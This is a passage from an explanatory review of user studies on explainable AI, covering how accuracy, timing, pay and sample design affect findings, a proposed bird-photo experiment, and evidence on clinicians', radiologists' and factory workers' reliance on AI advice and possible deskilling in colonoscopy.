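| 25% (as in the study) | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 70.5% | 64.5% |

The ranking changes when about one answer in six is wrong. The lead for ingredients at a 10% error rate could be due to chance, because the two explanations did not differ significantly when the AI was right. But in a study where half the advice is wrong, whatever makes people doubt the advice will clearly do better. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the features of the explanations had surprisingly little effect.

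In one sample design, the Dagstuhl seminar suggests that the AI makes three mistakes in 20 images, because more might destroy participants' trust. In another, the AI is right 80% of the time and researchers report results separately for right and wrong advice. Separate results are useful because readers can recalculate the total for their own system, as in the table.

Stumpf and colleagues leave open whether researchers should tell participants the model's real accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95%. Giving a false figure seems a mistake, because participants who believe that a model is right 95% of the time have good reason to follow it closely, and the researchers could not call this over-reliance.

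### Do timing and pay matter?

Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to decide provisionally before seeing the AI's recommendation. An explanation designed to make people think might therefore help when they see the recommendation immediately but add nothing when they decide first. Researchers should use the same order as the real system, or randomly split participants between the two orders.

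Pay can have a similar effect. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for correct ones. An explanation that takes effort to check may look useless to people paid a flat fee, as Buçinca and colleagues' participants were. Bonuses also need careful design. In the pension study, the bonus for a choice fell by a quarter for each year of error, so a choice eight years off earned the same as one four years off, and participants who were already far off had no financial reason to get closer.

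### How many people and how many cases?

Peters and Carman examined 220 user studies of explainable AI published between 2012 and 2022. Most gave no reason for their sample size, and most papers drew conclusions about a wider group of people than they had studied.

In the meal experiment, only 19 people saw the AI's answers without explanations, and 65 saw them with explanations. The test comparing these groups treated their 2,016 answers as if each came from a different person, which made the sample look larger than it was. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the six-point benefit is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, which is better evidence than the p-value.

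The number of cases matters as much as the number of participants. If every participant sees the same 20 images and the model is wrong on three, the measure of over-reliance depends entirely on those three. One unusually obvious mistake could make people look vigilant. Recruiting a thousand more participants would not help, because they would all see the same three mistakes.

### How can a study show that a feature makes no difference?

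A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a feature has no effect, since the study may have been too small to detect one. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the chosen limits.

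Shymanski and colleagues set the limit at half a year for errors in the pension task. They could rule out a larger difference between placebos and no explanation, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference. For satisfaction with the AI, they set the limit at half a point on a seven-point scale, and the two kinds of explanation just passed (p = 0.048). Judging by the published statistics, the same data would have failed with a limit of 0.4 points. Researchers should therefore choose the limit before they see the results and explain why a smaller difference wouldn't matter.

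### A protocol for testing all three features

Suppose a nature reserve has a concept bottleneck model that sorts bird photos into five species and is right 80% of the time. Volunteers will check its labels. The developers want to know whether to add a heatmap, a confidence display and editable concepts such as "speckled".

**Conditions.** Each feature comes in several versions, including a control that looks similar but lacks the part under test.

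| Feature | Versions | Planned comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | None; a placebo that colours the whole bird evenly; the real heatmap | Real heatmap against placebo |
| Confidence | The model's overall accuracy, repeated on every photo; its confidence in this label | Confidence in this label against overall accuracy |
| Concepts | None; visible; editable | Editable against visible |

The versions combine in 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 ways. The researchers randomly assign 40 people to each combination and another 80 to work without the model, 800 in total. They recruit birdwatchers similar to the reserve's volunteers. Participants see the label immediately, as volunteers will.

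Each person judges 40 photos. The model has labelled 32 of them correctly and 8 wrongly. The photos come from a pool of 200, so the result doesn't depend on a few odd pictures. Participants who work with the model learn that it is right 80% of the time. All participants first practise on other photos with outcome feedback, and they earn the same amount for each right answer in the test. Those who worked with the model then predict its labels for 12 new photos with all three features hidden. The model gets half of these photos wrong.

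The **main measure** is the share of the 40 photos that a person labels correctly. The analysis counts everyone in their assigned group, including people who could edit the concepts but never did. Suppose the reserve decides that a gain of less than three percentage points isn't worth the extra clutter. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, 240 people on each side of a comparison give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain at a significance limit of 0.017, which is stricter because there are three planned comparisons. A pilot study should check the assumed standard deviation, and the analysis should treat both the people and the photos as samples.

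A feature fails on the main measure if the confidence interval rules out a gain of three points or more. If the interval includes both zero and three, the result is inconclusive. Other measures help to show why a feature failed.

| Feature | Further measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Correct predictions of the model's labels | People predict the model no better after real heatmaps than after placebos |
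| Confidence | Shares of right and wrong labels that people accept | People become more cautious about right and wrong labels alike |
| Editable concepts | Wrong labels corrected, right labels spoiled, and time taken | Edits spoil as many labels as they correct, or take too long for the gain |

A heatmap could help people predict the model's output without improving their decisions. The reserve might then show it only to the person who maintains the model, and not to the volunteers.

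The researchers have to vary the features separately because they can't tell from a test of the complete system which one helped. If accuracy rises by four points with all three, the confidence display may account for the whole gain, and the heatmap may even have reduced it. They also have to vary the features together, because one may work only in combination with another. A volunteer can use a low confidence score to decide which photo to check and the concepts to decide what to correct, so each feature might add one point alone, but the two together might add five.

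Such combined effects are harder to detect. Comparing real heatmaps with placebos uses 240 people on each side, but testing whether editing helps more when people also see the confidence in each label requires comparing four groups of 120. This doubles the uncertainty, so matching the precision of the heatmap comparison would take four times as many people. This study could reliably detect a combined effect only if it were about five points or more.

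The developers will also want to know which of the 18 versions is best. With only 40 people per version, the top result will partly be due to luck. They should test the winning version again on new participants and compare it with both the model alone and people working without the model.

### What can computed scores screen out?

At half an hour each, 800 participants would spend 400 hours on the experiment, while a computer can score thousands of heatmaps overnight and get the same scores the next day. The Dagstuhl seminar therefore recommends checking an explanation's correctness and stability before testing it on people. AIhub calls for more efficient ways to evaluate methods because studies with real users take so long.

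Computed scores can identify features that have little chance of helping:

- a heatmap, if hiding the highlighted parts changes the model's output no more than hiding random parts
- a confidence display, if confidence is no higher for right labels than for wrong ones
- editable concepts, if the model's answers don't improve even when a script enters the true values

Developers need more than one score, because a program that produced the same heatmap for every photo would be perfectly stable but useless. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues therefore distinguish continuity, which requires similar explanations for similar cases, from separability, which requires different explanations for different cases.

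Computed scores can also help researchers interpret a failed user study. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) argues that explanation methods need their own validation, because the quality of the model being explained can distort the results of a user study. For example, a correct heatmap of a bad model may look absurd, and participants may blame the heatmap rather than the model.

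But a good score is only a reason to start testing with people. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the participants failed to predict the AI well even with fully correct heatmaps. Many researchers stop at the scores. According to *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), 56% of explainability papers at leading machine-learning conferences claimed to test correctness, while only 11% included a user study. The survey left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

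### Can language models replace the participants?

A language model could take the volunteer's place and use the photo and the display to choose a species. This would take little more effort than computing a score, and it could reveal confusing instructions or show that a display lacks the information needed for the task. Guo and colleagues' language-model judge offers modest support for this approach, because it became more accurate when given useful information, though it did not seem to use all of it.

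A bigger difficulty is that user study results often depend on what people ignore. In earlier experiments, most people never opened a chatbot's sources, and many of those who could edit concepts never did. A language model normally processes everything in its input, so it is more like the participants in the meal experiment who had to study the explanations to predict the AI's answer. Researchers could instruct it to skip the heatmap a third of the time, but then they would be building in the behaviour they wanted to measure.

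Reproducing a famous experiment would be weak evidence that simulated participants work, because the result may have been in the language model's training data. A better test would be to have the model predict the results of the bird experiment before any person takes part, including how much each feature helps and how many people never use it. Even if those predictions were accurate, the simulation might not work for X-rays or loan applications, where people bring different knowledge to the task.

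## Do the findings hold for professionals and in daily use?

The main finding about explanations largely holds for doctors. They usually decide better with a model's advice, and an explanation often adds little. The clearest exception comes from an electronics factory. Much less is known about daily use, because most experiments with professionals are short.

### What do studies with doctors measure?

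*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies, all of which used a real model rather than a simulated one. In 75 of them, participants had medical training, so they were much closer to the intended users than most paid volunteers are. But the samples were often small, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies.

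| What researchers examined | Studies, out of 82 |
|---|---|
| Trust | 29 |
| How well users did the task with the system | 23 |
| Whether users felt in control | 4 |
| The model's certainty | 4 |
| Reliance | 2 |
| Explanation correctness | 1 |

This literature therefore contains a good deal about whether doctors trust a system, but very little about whether they follow it in the right cases. It also contains little about uncertainty and intervenability.

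*Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, by Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, surveyed 42 evaluations published between 2018 and 2023. In 24 of them, the experts gave opinions, for instance on the quality of an explanation, but made no decisions about patients. Twenty-nine evaluations had no statistical test to back their results, and none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. Half of the papers reported a positive effect.

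A common design in the survey, used in 14 papers, compared doctors working alone with doctors given AI advice and explanations. This design can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the advice. Very few papers compared the same AI's advice with and without explanations.

### Do explanations protect doctors from a biased model?

Jabbour and colleagues made that comparison in a 2023 study of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states, the subject of the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They did two cases alone, then six with an AI's assessment, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately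 biased. About half also saw heatmaps.

Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the AI moved them from that figure, in percentage points.

| | Advice only | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Without heatmaps, the biased model lowered clinicians' performance by almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. Adding heatmaps reduced the loss by about two points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point reduction would leave clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

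The heatmaps did reveal the problem. Some highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which clinicians are well placed to know is irrelevant to the diagnosis. But a heatmap only marks a location, without showing which property of that location matters. Colin and colleagues suspected the same weakness in their fox images. Because ribs lie across the lungs on a chest X-ray, a clinician may have mistaken highlighted bone for highlighted lung.

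Doctors can make the same mistake as an AI without having followed it, so counting every shared mistake as over-reliance can overstate the problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared doctors who could see the AI's suggestions with doctors who couldn't, for whom the AI ran in the background. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), and those who couldn't made it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference wasn't statistically significant.

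### How much does an explanation add to the advice?

Skin cancer is a good test because dermatologists already share a vocabulary for what they see. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a model that named features such as "thick reticular or branched lines" and outlined them on the image. This provides some of the information that heatmaps leave out. The researchers asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with its answer and explanation.

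Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, repeated the last two stages with 76 dermatologists and an improved model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a three-stage experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, with heatmaps as the explanation.

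| Task | Alone | With the AI's answer | With answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Melanoma, 2025 | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |

(The melanoma figures average the accuracy on melanomas and on moles.)

In both experiments that included unaided doctors, the advice added five or six points and the explanation added less than one, which could be due to chance. In the 2025 study, the explanation added a statistically significant 2.8 points. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so the gain was less than half an image per person. They also saw the same images in both stages, always with the explanation second, and a second look may have helped. However, the 2024 study also seems to have repeated its images between the last two stages, and scores rose little. Chanda and colleagues suggest other reasons for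 the better result, including a more accurate model and a display that showed only the explanation the model was most confident about.

In the 2024 study, explanations raised doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%, but did not clearly improve their accuracy. A hospital that judged the explanations by its doctors' confidence would therefore have overrated them. Doctors also agreed with the AI slightly more often when it gave explanations. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 68%, although this increase could be due to chance.

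In the last stage of that study, doctors also saw how certain the AI was. Their trust barely changed, averaging 6.95 when the AI was confident and 6.96 when it wasn't. Their confidence in their own diagnosis was slightly higher when the AI was confident (7.82 against 7.69). Because doctors saw the explanation and the certainty display together, the study can't isolate the effect of either, but the results don't suggest that doctors used the display to decide when to doubt the AI.

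Written reasons have had a larger but less certain effect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, every case with a scan and a short description. One group worked without GPT-4. The other groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

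| Help | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Gain over radiologists working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw only the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Part of this gain must come from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more case out of 20 right when asked to reason step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. But this check also removed cases where the AI's help could have mattered most. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better in an analysis of all the cases that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

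Radiologists adopted a wrong first diagnosis from GPT-4 at least 63% of the time when it headed a list of five, 30% when it came with reasoning, and between 25% and 31% when it was given alone. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Adding reasoning to the diagnosis didn't make radiologists any better at rejecting wrong advice than giving the diagnosis alone.

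### Why did heatmaps help factory workers?

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report one of the largest benefits of an explanation among professionals. They tested 48 workers, the whole available shift at a Siemens electronics factory. In a copy of a real task at the factory, each worker had 35 minutes to inspect 200 product images for faults such as missing components. All the workers saw the AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspected fault. A second experiment used the same design with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

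| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Faults or lesions caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faulty and faultless products, or on X-rays with and without lesions.)

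In the factory, heatmaps made workers better at following correct advice and overruling wrong advice, without slowing them down. Radiologists with heatmaps followed correct advice more often but also overruled wrong advice less often. Their accuracy rose because they raised fewer false alarms. Judging by the published averages, they reported a lesion in about 23% of X-rays without one, compared with 32% for radiologists who saw only the score. This benefit may be larger in everyday work, where most X-rays show no lesion.

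One likely reason for the difference is that factory workers could check the heatmap against a picture of a faultless product. If the heatmap highlighted a corner of a circuit board, they could compare that corner with the picture. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs, and must still decide whether the highlighted shadow is a lesion. This fits Fok and Weld's account, in which explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. But every worker saw the picture, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether it made the heatmap more useful.

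In the factory, the AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and workers with heatmaps beat it by less than one percentage point on average. They caught the same share of faults as the AI and wrongly rejected fewer good products. Workers who saw only the score did much worse than the AI. Neither experiment had a group without AI, so the results show how much adding heatmaps to the score helped, but not whether the score itself did.

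### Do experience and real work change the results?

Studies disagree about whether explanations help experienced professionals more. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found only four studies that related experience to performance. In one, the most experienced doctors gained the most from explained AI and the least experienced lost the most, while another found no differences. The two melanoma studies also disagree. In the first, clinicians with more experience examining moles with a skin microscope benefited slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely used one got worse. In the second, years of experience made no difference. The two studies measured different kinds of experience, and a doctor can practise for 20 years but seldom use the microscope.

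Experiments also simplify professional work. Half of the images in the 2025 melanoma study showed melanomas, whereas most moles in a clinic are clearly harmless. The dermatologists had no patient history, and their mistakes could not harm a patient. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found 11 in which doctors' trust matched the AI's competence. In three of those 11, people still sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short, and both conditions are more common on a busy ward than in an online survey.

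For at least one kind of aid, evidence from real patients is less encouraging than evidence from test cases. During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible polyps on the live video. Doctors expected this to help them find more polyps because of results from randomised trials, but later studies of routine practice have cast doubt on the benefit. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

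| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the trial, only the less experienced doctors clearly benefited from software that marks where a polyp may be. The software doesn't explain its marks, so the trial tested the effect of advice without explanations.

### Do people learn from a model, or lose their own skill?

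After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change in either group once the software was gone. In the unadjusted results, the less experienced doctors seem to have kept about half of their improvement, but their patients in the last phase were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more likely to turn up.

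*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found only one study, from Poland, with direct evidence that using AI may erode doctors' skills. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A drop of that size in three months would be alarming if lost skill caused all of it, but differences in the patients or the season may explain part of it.

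The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also counted different kinds of polyp. The Polish doctors still had the AI for some patients and may have come to expect it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether.

Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Less experienced doctors would normally improve over two years, so a stable detection rate could hide a loss of skill that cancelled out that improvement. Some of them also performed few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14.

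### Why can't a short experiment show whether people stop checking?

A participant who sees a heatmap for the first time has a reason to study it, if only curiosity. After months of seeing heatmaps that nearly always look reasonable, the same person may glance at the label and move on. Anthropic's study of coding agents suggested that attention may fade even within one session. But the experiments with doctors described here ended long before anyone could form a daily habit.

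Short sessions also contain too few errors to show whether people get worse at catching them. Suppose an email filter is wrong on one email in 20, and a reader catches 60% of its mistakes in the first week but only 40% after six months. To detect this decline reliably, a researcher would need about 97 mistakes, and so about 1,900 emails, at each point, whereas a half-hour session with 40 emails would contain about two mistakes.

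Researchers can learn more from a long study by adding cases with known answers. A hospital could slip old X-rays into a radiologist's daily list, including some that the model gets wrong, and record how many of those mistakes the radiologist catches each month. Using old cases puts no patient at risk. They must be rare, though, because a radiologist who expects planted errors will check more carefully than usual.

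Eye tracking could show whether people still read the explanations. In the 2025 melanoma study, dermatologists' eyes paused about 23 times per image when they disagreed with the AI and 17 times when they agreed. The study covered one short set of images, but repeating the measurement after a week and again after six months would show whether doctors had stopped looking at the explanations.

Researchers could test whether parts of the display still affect decisions by hiding them at random. If the software omits the explanation in one case in ten, researchers can compare those cases with the rest every month, and a shrinking difference would mean that the explanation affects decisions less. Omitting the model's advice in another tenth would let them track users' unaided skill while the system is still in use.

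Clinics could introduce the system on randomly chosen dates, so that researchers can compare them with clinics still waiting and separate a loss of skill from changes in patients or seasons. To test whether staff learn from explanations, researchers could give some staff the model's answers alone and others the answers with explanations, remove both after several months and test everyone on new cases. Developers may replace the model before such a study ends. The Norwegian trial ran for more than three and a half years with a software version its researchers had chosen at the start.
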